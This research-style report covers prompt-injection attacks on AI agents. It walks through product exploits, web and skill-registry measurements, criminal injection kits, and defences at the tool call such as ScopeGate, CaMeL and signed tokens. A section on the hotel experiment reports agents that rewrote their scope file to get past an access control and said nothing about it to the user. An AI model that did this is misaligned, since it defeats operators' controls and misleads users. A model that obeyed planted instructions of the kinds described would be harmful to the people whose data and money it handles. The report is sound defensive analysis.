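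The researchers got Muse to export their page as a document, which it did using the Chromium browser. The page exploited a flaw that let the researchers run their own code where Muse was working. A weakness in Sentinel then let them send the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server. They could also alter both, changing Muse's record of what the user had told it. They then used flaws in the Linux operating system to take full control of the virtual machine and reach the login credentials.

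In most of the other cases, the agent made a harmful request with a tool it was supposed to have. In this one, the attacker's code took over the environment the agent ran in, so the model's later choices didn't matter. Even a model that ignored every planted instruction would have been at risk if a user had asked it to turn the page into a PDF. Training the model wouldn't fix this, but updating the browser software and isolating the document converter would help.

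Meta had patched the reported flaws before NebuSec published, and nobody reported any real attacks. The researchers didn't get from one user's virtual machine to another's or to the host computer. But the affected user could lose every account whose credentials were in the machine.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the main demonstrations. "User's part" means what an honest user had to do for the attack to work.

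| Target | Where the outsider could write | Authority within reach | User's part | Effect shown | Fixed or exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot (EchoLeak) | Email | Employee's mail, files and chats | Asked an ordinary question | Private data left in an image address | Fixed May 2025; no known exploitation |
| GitHub MCP server | Public issue | Public and private repositories | Asked about issues and allowed the tool calls | Private details became public | Needs controls outside the server |
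| Cursor | Content the agent read | Commands on the programmer's computer | Nothing, or approved a harmless-looking command | Attacker's program ran | Fixed January 2026; no known exploitation |
| Cline's sorting agent | Title of a public issue | Commands and a cache shared with the release job | Nothing | Unauthorized release, available for about eight hours | Reportedly exploited February 2026 |
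| Atlas with WhatsApp | Web page | Accounts open in the browser | Asked for a newsletter sign-up | Message sent to every contact | OpenAI strengthened its protections |
| Agentforce (ForcedLeak) | Public sales form | Customer records | Asked the agent to handle a lead | Records left in an image address | Fixed September 2025 |
| Atlas with Rufus | Content the browser agent read | Logged-in Amazon account | Used the browser agent | Second agent completed a purchase | OpenAI strengthened its protections |
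| Muse | Web page | Chats, memories and credentials | Assistant had to export the page | Data stolen and memories open to change | Fixed before publication; no known exploitation |

Like the attacks in research papers, these cases don't show how often attackers target each kind of product. Many of the researchers also work for companies that sell protection, and a dull failure in an unpopular product may go unreported. The reports also omit how many attempts failed before one worked, so they provide no success rate.

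Differences in disclosure also distort any count. Microsoft's flaw has a public record, while Invariant Labs found a problem that no change to GitHub's server could fix. According to TechRadar, Meta fixed the flaws NebuSec found without publicly acknowledging them. A vendor that publishes every flaw will look worse than one that fixes flaws quietly, even if its product is safer.

GCVE's record of EchoLeak includes a score from EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the chance that a vulnerability will be exploited in the next 30 days. In November 2026, about 18 months after Microsoft had patched Copilot, the score was about 7%. This estimate is not evidence that attackers were still breaking into Copilot this way.

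### Which targets are most exposed

The cases let us compare what an attacker could do if a model followed his text. Browser agents are the most open to outsiders, since any page, post or message they read may contain planted instructions. They also have very broad authority, because they can act in every account the user has left logged in. A personal assistant with many linked accounts has similarly broad exposure and authority. An office assistant like Copilot accepts text from any sender, but the text has no effect until a search retrieves it. In EchoLeak, the assistant could read the employee's data but not change it.

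Attacks on payments and public releases are often hard to reverse. A company can correct a payout account if it notices the change before the next payment, but it may not recover money already sent. Cline withdrew the unauthorized release within hours, but OpenClaw remained on the computers of people who had already installed the release. Stolen data is worse in this respect because it can't be made secret from the attacker again. A changed record can be restored if someone has a clean copy.

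Human review gives these targets limited protection. In EchoLeak, users had nothing to approve, because Copilot only wrote an answer and the browser loaded an image. In Cursor, a programmer could read `git branch` correctly and still approve it. GitHub users could have stopped the theft, since a call that opened a private repository would look odd during a review of public issues. But a user who had chosen "Always Allow" wouldn't see the call. Review works best for rare actions whose effects fit on one screen, such as a payment that shows the payee, the account and whether the account is new.

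For an individual user, a browser agent with access to logged-in accounts is probably the most exposed of these products. A coding agent connected to a release system can harm far more people, because one planted instruction may affect everyone who installs the software. Cline's maintainers could have greatly reduced that danger, without a better model, by letting their bug-sorting agent only read issues and attach labels, which is all the job requires. The planted title could then have made the agent mislabel a bug report, but not install the attacker's software.

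## Measurements of planted instructions in the wild

Most of the people who planted text in the product demonstrations were researchers. Security companies search public websites, software registries and criminal forums to find out what attackers do. In their reports, they sometimes treat a hostile instruction as if finding it proved that someone had fallen victim to it.

Four things have to happen before a company loses money: someone plants the text, an agent reads it, the agent obeys it, and the action does harm that nobody stops or reverses. In an invented example, an outsider emails the notice about `acct_ATTACKER_999` to 1,000 companies. Agents at 100 of them read it, 5 agents change the supplier's account, and 2 companies send a payment before anyone notices. A researcher could truthfully report 1,000, 100, 5 or 2 cases, depending on which step they count. Most public evidence is about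 planting because anyone can search the web for planted text, while usually only the companies that run agents can see what the agents read and did.

### Google's search of public pages

In April 2026, Google published results from a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly web snapshots that each cover 2 to 3 billion pages. Most of these pages are static and come from the English-speaking web, including blogs, forums and comment sections.

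Google's researchers first looked for phrases that often appear in injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches were harmless, because research papers and security articles quote the same phrases. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a note telling AI agents not to follow its examples, so a phrase search could flag it as an attack. For the next step, Google used its Gemini model to assess each passage's purpose and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

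Google found text with several purposes:

- Pranks, such as invisible text telling an assistant to change its tone.
- Guidance asking assistants to add context to their summaries.
- Promotion of a business, in one case with text that an automated marketing tool seemed to have written.
- Attempts to keep agents away, including one that lured them to a page that never finishes loading.
- Attempts to steal data, which were few and crude. Google's example was a website author's experiment.
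- Commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work.

Google labels only the theft and deletion attempts as malicious. It found few advanced attacks, even though researchers in 2025 had published working methods for stealing data.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute counts. Chance could easily explain a rise from 25 pages to 33, but is much less likely to explain one from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each snapshot. A snapshot of 3 billion pages would contain about 50% more malicious pages than one of 2 billion, even if they were equally common in both.

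### How common the text is, and how old

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) identified 9,676 Common Crawl pages with prompt injections in October 2025. If the search covered a whole monthly snapshot, that is about one page in 200,000 to 300,000. The rate was lower on the 10,000 most popular domains and rose sharply beyond the top 100,000, although some popular job-listing, shopping and web-hosting domains also had higher rates.

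Much of the injected text was old. The researchers retrieved earlier copies of 89–95% of the pages, depending on how far back they looked. Of the copies from three months earlier, 93% already contained an injection, as did 65% of those from a year earlier. The sample leaves out pages whose owners had since removed the text, so the 65% figure doesn't show how common injections were across the web a year earlier.

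If the total number of pages with injections had grown in three months by the 32% that Google reported, at least 24% of them would have been less than three months old (0.32 ÷ 1.32). In the October sample, the share was at most about 17%, even if every missing page was new. Either malicious text was growing faster than other planted text, or growth sped up after October, so Google's rate may not apply to all planted text.

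### Pages that ask an agent to pay

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published the same week as Google's post, described ten live pages that the security company Forcepoint had found. Two targeted agents that could spend money. One had a comment in its code with a PayPal link, a fixed sum of $5,000 and the steps for completing the payment. The other used its metadata, which describes the page to software, to steer agents towards a Stripe donation link.

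Sewani infers from the detail in the PayPal text that its author meant it for immediate use. The detail is reasonable evidence of intent, but he documents no agent that followed the instructions and no payment. His conclusion that every case ends in a real-world action describes the attack's intended outcome.

Several of the ten examples look more like jokes. One asks for a poem about corn, another asks for the word "cows" to be repeated, and a third is labeled "AI funnies". Sewani also sees similar wording on several sites as a sign of organized tools, though website owners can copy a joke from one another. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint sells protection against such pages. Its ten examples can't be used to calculate a rate because there is no count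 of the pages searched.

The payment scam that Zscaler found is stronger evidence of criminal intent. Its site offered documentation for a fake Python library and used search keywords to attract developers and their agents. Hidden text presented a $3 licence as the fix for a software error, payable by card or with about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. Zscaler linked the site to ten GitHub repositories that led to similar pages.

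Zscaler could look for victims because cryptocurrency payments are public. The wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, so the payments may have come from an earlier scam. Because the page also showed its offer to human visitors, even a payment of the right size wouldn't prove that an agent had sent it. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Amit Banker of Zscaler suggests that the attacker chose small sums to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. If so, a limit on each payment would give little protection unless the operator also capped total spending.

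Zscaler found a second site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the official address. None of the 26 models Zscaler tested accepted the fake site as official when they also had the real site's content. Without that content, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. An operator can therefore reduce this risk by giving the agent a verified address. The test didn't measure how often agents reached the fake site.

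Unit 42 found hidden text on a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount. The text was meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve the scam. Unit 42's report calls this a real-world bypass, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against an ad reviewer in use. The report rates the severity of attacks by what the attacker wanted, so a clumsy command to delete files can rate as critical even if no agent would run it.

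### Flagged skills and MCP servers

Attackers can also publish tools for agents to use. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox Security, which sells security products, analysed 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. The components included ordinary software packages, MCP servers and agent skills, which are sets of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teach an agent to do a task.

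Among the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% contained code that runs as soon as someone installs or imports the component. For flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%.

These are shares of flagged items, so they don't mean that a quarter of all skills are poisoned. If Ox flagged 100 MCP servers in a registry of 10,000, 22% of them would be 0.22% of the registry. If it flagged 1,000, 22% would be 2.2% of the registry. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report how many items Ox flagged, so we can't calculate the share of all items that are poisoned.

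Other scans do give shares of all the skills they examined. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security company ESET scanned 900,000 skills, found more than 25,000 suspicious (about 2.8%) and blocked more than 3,000 as malicious (about 0.3%). Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from the ClawHub registry, and its reviewers confirmed 76 as malicious (1.9%). If Ox's 26% applied to the skills ESET blocked, prompt injection would affect about 0.09% of all the skills ESET scanned. This is a rough estimate because the companies used different samples and definitions.

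Many malicious components run the attacker's code once someone installs them, whether or not an agent obeys any planted text. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes FakeGit, a campaign that used about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub repositories to spread malware. More than 800 of the repositories posed as skills or MCP servers.

Ox also found that 82% of the malicious components were already malicious in the first version it saw, so saving a copy of a tool's description and blocking later changes does not protect against those. But tools can also become malicious later. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, an earlier Ox study of 15,465 MCP servers found that more than 2% of their 5,095 hostnames no longer led anywhere. Some were for sale, so a buyer could impersonate the server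 that used to be there.

### Injection tools for sale

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing tools to attack agents. The report relies on research that Proofpoint, an email security company, published in July. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools, advertised on closed forums from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions.

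Unlike most phishing, the calendar tool doesn't need the user to act. Some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, so an agent that summarizes the day's meetings may read the planted text. Criminals also planned to put instructions in advertisements, including in the alt text of images. An advertisement could then carry the instructions onto a website whose owner had no part in the attack.

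Some of these tools may not work. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process the text in one sample PDF, because of where the tool put it. It calls the methods experimental and says that most reports of prompt injection still come from research and speculation rather than observed attacks. It attributes this to criminals having little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works. The advertisements are good evidence that someone hopes to sell such tools, but not that anyone has bought one or used it successfully.

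Talk on criminal forums is weaker evidence. Help Net Security reports that the security company Bitsight followed 16 forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67%. Discussion of AI in general rose by 45%, so mentions of these topics rose by only about 15% relative to that (1.67 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 1.15). The 67% also includes mentions by people who want to use agents to attack others, and Bitsight gives no separate figure for injection. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49% over the same months, partly because of police action and moves to closed channels, so forum discussion can be a poor measure of how crime is changing.

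### The search for victims

The table shows how far each kind of evidence goes from planted text towards a loss.

| Evidence | Planted | Read by an agent | Obeyed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawls and monitoring | Yes | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Scans of skills and MCP servers | Yes | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Forum posts and advertised tools | Preparation only | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
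| Zscaler's payment scam | Yes | In a test | By 4 of 26 models in a test | No matching payment found |
| Cline's unauthorized release | Reported | Reported | Reported, but not confirmed | Unwanted software on users' computers |

Cline is the closest of these to a confirmed victim, but the role of a planted instruction in the theft of its token is still unconfirmed.

Secondary accounts can make the evidence look stronger than it is. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, claims that the campaigns Zscaler found resulted in financial losses. Zscaler documented agent payments only in its own test, which used no real money. The OECD entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated, so anyone using such entries to count victims should check the original report first.

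One possible loss is much larger. In the references of an alert about the Zscaler campaigns, Rescana lists a LinkedIn post with the claim in its title that Morse code tricked AI agents into sending $175,000 in cryptocurrency. The title alone doesn't confirm the payment or show who planted the message, but it is a reason not to claim that planted text has never cost anyone money.

The lack of confirmed victims doesn't show that there are few. A payment by a misled agent looks like any other payment in the bank's records, and a company that discovers the cause may prefer not to disclose it. Investigators would need the agent's logs to connect the payment to an email the agent read earlier.

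### Text that crawls miss

A web crawl doesn't reach private email, shared folders, support tickets or a company's internal documents, so it would miss the false notice to the supplier's customer, EchoLeak's email and ForcedLeak's sales form. Common Crawl also skips most social media, because it doesn't enter sites that require a login or disallow crawlers. Google says people have found injections on social media, and it plans a separate study of them.

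Some planted instructions on public websites are also hard to find. A website can detect that a visitor is probably an AI agent and send it a page containing the instructions, while an ordinary crawler gets a harmless one. An archive of mostly static pages may miss instructions in an advertisement that loads only when someone visits.

Google's method would miss some attacks even on the pages it searched, because its first step looks for familiar phrases. A request that resembles a routine part of the job may contain none of them. A false supplier record contains only an account number, with no instruction, and a crawler has no way to check whether the number is correct.

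## Audits and tests of checks at the privileged call

A search for suspicious text won't find a false account number, and training doesn't reliably stop a model from acting on one. But ordinary software still has to run the tool call a misled model writes, so an operator can stop the attack at that point without knowing which message misled the model.

To compare the available controls, suppose the company's payment agent also handles refunds and customer records. An employee asks it to work through the morning's mail, and an outsider's message could lead to any of three bad calls:

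- A tool the task never needed. The message gets the agent to export the customer database.
- The right tool with a wrong argument. The message gets the agent to replace `acct_MERCHANT_001` with `acct_ATTACKER_999`.
- An allowed call based on false facts. A customer claims that a £15 order never arrived, and the agent refunds the card that paid for it. The tool, the card and the amount all comply with company policy, but the parcel did arrive.

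### Default checks in three agent frameworks

Developers often use a framework to run tool calls. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. He looked for code that compares a call's argument values with a policy and blocks the call if they don't comply. All three frameworks limit which tools a model can call, but none checks the argument values against a policy by default.

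LangChain finds the tool by the name the model gave, usually checks that the arguments have the right types, and runs the tool. A developer can attach callbacks that observe the call, but their return values don't block it. The developer can also add a step that waits for a person's approval. LlamaIndex works similarly. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but doesn't treat it as a security event, so an operator may never learn that an attacker tried.

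Stripe's toolkit involves the most money. A developer can choose which actions the toolkit offers and give it a key with restricted permissions. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, the customer and the payment identifier as the model wrote them.

When Mellafe Zuvic passed the payout change to `acct_ATTACKER_999` through LangChain's normal path, the mocked payment system applied it. A companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result. He doesn't call this a vulnerability in the frameworks, because their design leaves the check to the developer. The audit shows what happens when a developer adds no check, but not how many working agents lack one. It covers particular versions of the code and excludes Stripe's remote server, which may have its own checks.

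Capability gating stops the database export only if the export tool isn't on the agent's list of allowed tools, and a developer usually writes one list for all of the agent's tasks. If staff sometimes ask the agent for an export, the tool is also available when the agent is only handling mail.

### ScopeGate's five stages

To fill the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate, a program that runs between the model and its tools. The operator writes a policy in advance, and no language model takes part in the decision. The payout change meets its stages in this order:

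1. Scope. The policy must list the tool. It lists `update_payout_account`, so the call continues.
2. Authorization. If the policy restricts an argument, the value must belong to an allowed set. The set for the account contains only `acct_MERCHANT_001`, so ScopeGate refuses the call here and the tool never runs.
3. Money ceiling. For a payment or refund, the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a limit.
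4. Idempotency. An action with lasting effects may need a key from trusted software, which identifies the operation so that the payment service can recognize a repeat.
5. Default deny. The call runs only if it has passed every earlier stage, and any error in the check counts as a refusal.

The tests began with 48 unauthorized calls that used tricks such as look-alike letters, invisible characters, misspelled tool names and odd amounts. ScopeGate refused all 48. An earlier prototype had let one through because its amount was NaN ("not a number"). Any comparison with NaN is false, so a check that only rejects amounts above the limit lets NaN through. The final version requires the amount to be a real number within the range.

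In a second test, the model GLM-5.2 attacked ScopeGate over 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, 9 malformed calls and 2 harmless ones. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorized calls. It also stopped every unauthorized payout in the tests on the WhatsApp payment replica.

ScopeGate always gives the same answer to the same call under the same policy, so these counts show that 77 particular calls failed and don't estimate a success rate. Another call might exploit an unnoticed mistake, as the NaN call did. Mellafe Zuvic wrote the program and chose the tests, and he recommends outside testers and longer attacks.

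The published algorithm also has limits that the tests didn't cover. It checks each argument against a separate list of allowed values, but doesn't check whether two arguments belong together. Suppose the allowed set contains the accounts of 300 suppliers, one of them dishonest. He could send a message that gets the agent to set his own account as another supplier's payout account. The other supplier's name and the account number would both pass. To prevent this, the operator would need a separate rule for each supplier, or a tool that looks up the account instead of taking it as an argument.

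The algorithm also doesn't keep a running total, so with a limit of £20, a hundred refunds of £20 would all pass unless another system counted them. The idempotency stage checks only that a key is present, so the payment service has to reject duplicates.

### An experiment with 373 trials

Baig and colleagues tested a different remedy, removing the dangerous argument from the tools. Their agents worked on hotel records for a user whose credential covered three hotels but whose current task concerned one. The researchers wrote three versions of the tools. In the first, the agent supplied a hotel number, and the server checked that the user's credential covered that hotel. The second was the same, with a written rule telling the agent never to retrieve another hotel's records. The third took no hotel number from the agent, and the server got the hotel from the session.

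The agents ran on eight model configurations, including three tiers of GPT-5.6. In some trials, the user made an ordinary business request for the same figures from a second hotel, for comparison. In others, the user's message contained a fake system order, or the tool returned a guest note containing instructions. The researchers judged each trial by the server's log rather than the agent's account. The table shows the number of trials in which the agent obtained another hotel's records.

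| Test | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Two small open models | GPT-5.6, three tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request, with hotel number | 18 of 18 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 15 |
| Ordinary request, with number and written rule | 0 of 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0 of 15 |
| Ordinary request, no hotel number | 0 of 13 | 1 of 13 | 11 of 13 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 15 |
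| Fake system order, with hotel number | 0 of 13 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 15 |
| Planted guest note, with hotel number | 0 of 13 | 0 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 15 |

When the call included a hotel number, agents acted on the ordinary request in 26 trials, and the server returned the records in all 26. Its check worked as designed, because the user's credential covered the second hotel. These reads weren't obviously wrong, since a manager of three hotels may well want to compare them. Baig and colleagues count the reads as leaks because the task concerned one hotel, but the server had no record of that limit and so couldn't have enforced it.

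Only the guest note came from someone in a content attacker's position. It worked in 9 of 66 trials, all of them with Gemini. The 26 out of 26 figure therefore measures how the server treats a request once an agent makes it, not how often an outsider succeeds.

The written rule appears to work as well as removing the hotel number, but there is little evidence for it. Only the 18 Claude trials show that the rule changed anything, because GPT-5.6 refused without it. The paper also reports no leaks in 108 injection trials in which the rule was added or the hotel number was removed. Those trials are weak evidence for either defence because they used only Claude and GPT-5.6, which had resisted the same attacks in the unprotected version.

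### Agents that rewrote their own scope

When the tool had no parameter for a hotel number, no agent could get another hotel's records by calling it normally. But in 12 of the 56 trials with the ordinary request, the agent got the records another way.

The session's scope was stored in a plain text file, and these agents had command-line access. Five wrote a new file that named the other hotel, and seven edited the file they had been given. They then ran the tool again, and none mentioned the change in its answer to the user. The researchers' first detector looked for unfamiliar files, so it found only the five agents that had written new ones. Other agents used a session file from a neighbouring trial, and the log recorded their actions under that trial's agent.

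The agents did this while trying to complete an honest user's request after a control had stopped them, without any attacker asking them to. An attacker could plant instructions to do the same thing, so a company has to protect the scope from the agent as well as from outsiders.

Baig and colleagues ran Claude 15 times with command-line access, which made it possible to forge a scope, and 15 times without it. Claude didn't forge a scope in any of the runs. Because a model update can change this behaviour, they advise companies to control what the agent can reach rather than rely on it not to misuse its access.

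In the hotel company's real service, the scope comes from a signed token that an agent can't alter without breaking the signature. The researchers sent the deployed server requests with missing, expired, unsigned and altered tokens, and it refused them all. They didn't create a live token to test whether the server accepts valid ones.

Even a trustworthy scope has to cover all the data a query reaches. A booking at one hotel may point to a guest record created by another, because the company's hotels share one guest registry. In one relationship between tables, 15.72% of rows crossed between hotels this way. A filter on the bookings table alone would have passed the other hotel's guest names and phone numbers to the agent.

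### Agentic JWT and the faithful client

Besides removing a tool's arguments or checking their values, another approach is to put more information in the credential. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) starts from OAuth's assumption that an application with a valid token does what the user wants. That assumption was reasonable when the application was fixed code, but an agent's model chooses the steps as it runs.

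Goswami compares an OAuth scope to permission to enter a building. That permission doesn't specify whether the visitor came to attend a meeting or renovate the fifth floor. His proposal extends the JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format for signed statements about who holds a credential and what it allows.

The paper lists twelve threats using STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist for threat modelling. Most of them involve an attacker who steals a token, copies an agent's identity, or tampers with software or workflow definitions. The list also includes prompt injection and a weak agent that gets a stronger one to act for it, as in the ServiceNow attack.

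On the payout example, the protocol would work as follows:

1. The company registers each agent with its authorization server, along with the permitted workflow. The server stores an agent checksum, a short fingerprint calculated from the agent's prompt template, tools and settings.
2. When the finance agent needs to change a record, a small library in the same program recalculates the checksum and asks for a token.
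3. The server compares the two checksums. If workflow checks are on, it also confirms that this agent may perform this step now.
4. The server issues an intent token, which names the workflow, the step, the agent and the delegation chain, meaning the agents that passed the work along. It normally expires after about five minutes.
5. The finance agent signs its request with its own key, so another agent that copies the token can't use it.

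The false notice about `acct_ATTACKER_999` passes every check. The checksum still matches because it covers the prompt template but not the email inserted into it. Changing a supplier's record is a registered step of the workflow. The delegation chain correctly lists the orchestrator and the finance agent, but it doesn't record that an outsider chose the account number.

The token can also carry details such as which repository a coding agent may work on. An operator could use that field to name the permitted account, and the payment service could refuse any other. That would be per-call authorization, but somebody would still have to supply the right account from a source the attacker can't influence.

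Agentic JWT does more against the database export. An export isn't a step in handling mail, so the server can refuse to issue a token for it. That refusal depends on the workflow check, which is optional. *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026) leaves the check off by default in the June 2026 revision of the protocol.

The protocol also relies heavily on the library in the agent's program. The library reports its own checksum, which services can check against the correct values published by the server. A replacement library could pass this check by reporting a published value. The 2025 paper offers an optional defence in which secure hardware verifies the software. Without it, an agent that can edit files might defeat the protocol by replacing the library, much as Baig's agents rewrote their scope, though a content attacker would first have to get the agent to do so.

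The published evaluation is thin. Goswami describes a test system in which a supervisor and three other agents find and patch vulnerable software, once with ordinary tokens and once with intent tokens. He reports that with intent tokens the system blocked every threat request and added less than two milliseconds of delay. But the paper leaves the number of trials and the results for each threat to a later journal article. The 2026 protocol document refers readers to the 2025 paper for the experiments. Goswami also acknowledges that the system has trouble telling an injected instruction from text that legitimately fills a template, and that he hasn't tested this widely.

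The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2025), but publication doesn't mean that it endorses the protocol. Its records list this first version as an individual's draft that no working group had adopted. The draft explicitly excludes the safety of language models from its scope. The only measure the 2026 revision lists against prompt injection is validating inputs and outputs.

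### Tokens that can only get narrower

A token can also set limits on a tool's arguments. In *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, another individual draft submitted to the IETF, Niyikiza (2026) gives the example of a token for checking flights that also lets an agent buy a ticket and charge a corporate card. In the proposal, a token lists the permitted tools and the values each argument may take. Its holder can make a narrower token for the next agent without contacting the server that issued the original.

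Suppose the orchestrator holds a token for refunds of up to £100. It can give the finance agent a token for up to £20, and the finance agent can't raise that limit. Each token is signed with its parent's key and contains a fingerprint of the parent, so software in front of the refund tool can check the whole chain. If a token restricts one argument of a tool, that software also refuses any argument the token doesn't mention. This is stricter than ScopeGate's published algorithm, which ignores arguments that have no rule.

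These tokens can stop both the export and the use of the wrong account, but whether they do depends on who sets the limits and when. If the orchestrator may use any account and has already read the false notice, it could issue a token that permits only `acct_ATTACKER_999`. That token would be valid because it is narrower than its parent. Niyikiza warns that a misled agent in the middle of a chain can narrow limits in ways that help an attacker. To prevent this, the company could issue a token that permits only `acct_MERCHANT_001` before any agent opens the mail.

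The draft explicitly does not cover harmful actions that stay within a token's limits, so the dishonest refund would pass. It also has no way to cancel a single token and relies on short lifetimes instead.

### Checks on where a value came from

ScopeGate needs a list of correct accounts, but information-flow control can work without one because it checks where an account number came from. It labels each value with its source, such as "from the user" or "from an outside email", and may also label who can read it. When a program combines two values, the result keeps the restrictions of both. Before a tool runs, software compares the labels on its arguments with the rules for that tool.

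CaMeL applies this to agents. For the supplier's message, one model would read only the employee's request and write a short program, such as "open the message, extract the account number, update the supplier's record". A second model, which can't call tools, would read the email and return `acct_ATTACKER_999`. The interpreter running the program would label that value as coming from an outside email. If the rule for `update_payout_account` accepts only accounts from the company's verified records, the call fails.

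The attacker can't remove the label by planting text that tells the second model to describe the account as verified, because the interpreter stores the label outside the text.

Origin rules and lists of allowed values catch different mistakes. A list would let the dishonest supplier use his own verified account for someone else's payments, while an origin rule would block this because the account number came from his email. But if he telephoned the employee and she typed the false account into her request, the origin rule would accept it as hers, and a list that didn't contain the account would block it.

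Labels on values can also miss an outsider's influence on which value the agent chooses. Suppose an outsider's email leads the agent to pay supplier A instead of supplier B. Both account numbers may come from verified records, so their labels would not show that the email determined the choice. The system can catch this by labelling the decision too, but then almost everything the agent does after reading mail is labelled untrusted.

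In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL cut the success rate of fixed attacks on two older models to about 0.5%. But those tests included no rules about values from email, so they don't show how well origin rules would stop a false account number.

### A second model as the judge

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrows ideas from information-flow control but uses a language model to apply them. One agent proposes a tool call, and a supervising model decides whether it should run. The supervisor receives the system's instructions, the user's request and a cleaned summary of earlier steps, but not the email or web page itself. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether the arguments match what the user specified.

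The supervisor could easily stop the export, because it has nothing to do with the mail. The payout change is harder to judge. The employee asked the agent to work through her messages and didn't mention an account, so the supervisor has nothing reliable to compare with `acct_ATTACKER_999`. The attack succeeds if the supervisor permits the change, but refusing every account the user didn't type would also block legitimate changes.

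Ying and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 0.65% and a drop of only 1.45% in completed work. But the test attacks were handwritten, and on AgentDojo six of the seven kinds succeeded less than 4% of the time even with no defence, while the seventh succeeded 45% of the time. An attacker who knew about the supervisor might try to get a misleading phrase into the summary it reads.

The published procedure also lets revised calls run unchecked. When the supervisor rejects a call, it explains the problem and the first agent tries once more. A model that repeated the bad call would therefore get it through, so this design needs ordinary software such as ScopeGate as a further check on any action that could do serious damage.

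### Approval by a person

Strict rules block legitimate changes of bank account, so the company needs a way to allow them, usually by asking a person to approve the change. LangChain lets developers add an approval step, while in LlamaIndex the author of each tool has to build one in.

An approval step protects data only if software holds the call until the person has answered. In the hotel experiment, one agent asked the user to confirm that she was allowed to see the second hotel's figures but included them in the same answer, so her reply came too late to prevent the disclosure.

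The software also needs reliable evidence that someone approved. The 2026 version of Goswami's Agentic JWT lets a company mark a step as needing approval. Before issuing the token, the server looks for the approval step in a list of completed steps, which the agent's library sends with its request. If a compromised library can add the approval step to the list, the server may accept an approval that nobody gave. A record that the approver's device sends directly to the server would be safer.

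None of these studies measured how often people catch a bad request. The GitHub and Cursor cases give reason to doubt that people do so reliably, but they don't provide an error rate, and a rate measured among programmers approving commands might not apply to accountants approving bank details. A company would have to test its own reviewers by mixing false requests in with real ones.

The number of approval requests probably matters a great deal. Suppose the agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day, four of which introduce a new bank account (both figures are invented). Reviewing every call for ten seconds would take a person more than five and a half hours and leave no time to investigate any of them. If the company required approval for only the four new accounts, someone could phone each supplier.

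For a payout change, the reviewer's screen should show the old and new account numbers and note that the new one came from an email. The reviewer should call a phone number already on file, because the attacker may have put his own number in the message. An explanation written by the agent doesn't help much, since the agent may have based it on the same false email.

### The three attacks compared

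The table shows the effect of each control on the database export, the false account and the dishonest refund, assuming that the control works as designed and that every privileged call passes through it.

| Control | Database export | Payout to the wrong account | Refund for a parcel that arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gating | Stopped if the tool is off the agent's list | Allowed | Allowed |
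| ScopeGate | Stopped if the policy omits the tool | Stopped if the policy lists the valid accounts | Allowed up to the limit |
| Argument removed from the tool | No effect on other tools | Stopped if the tool looks up the account itself | Allowed |
| Agentic JWT | Stopped if workflow checks are on | Allowed without an added rule on the account | Allowed |
| Narrowing tokens | Stopped if the token omits the tool | Stopped if someone set the account before the agent read the mail | Allowed within the token's limits |
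| CaMeL | Stopped, because the plan doesn't include it | Stopped if a rule refuses accounts from email | Stopped only by a rule that also blocks honest claims made by email |
| AgentVisor | Probably stopped | Uncertain if the user named no account | Probably allowed |
| Human approval | Depends on the reviewer noticing | Depends on the reviewer checking the account elsewhere | Depends on the reviewer checking the delivery |

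Several controls stop the export, and the simplest is to leave the tool off the list for that task. Stopping the false account takes more work because someone has to decide which accounts are valid, or which sources may supply one. Installing an identity system such as Agentic JWT doesn't necessarily solve this problem.

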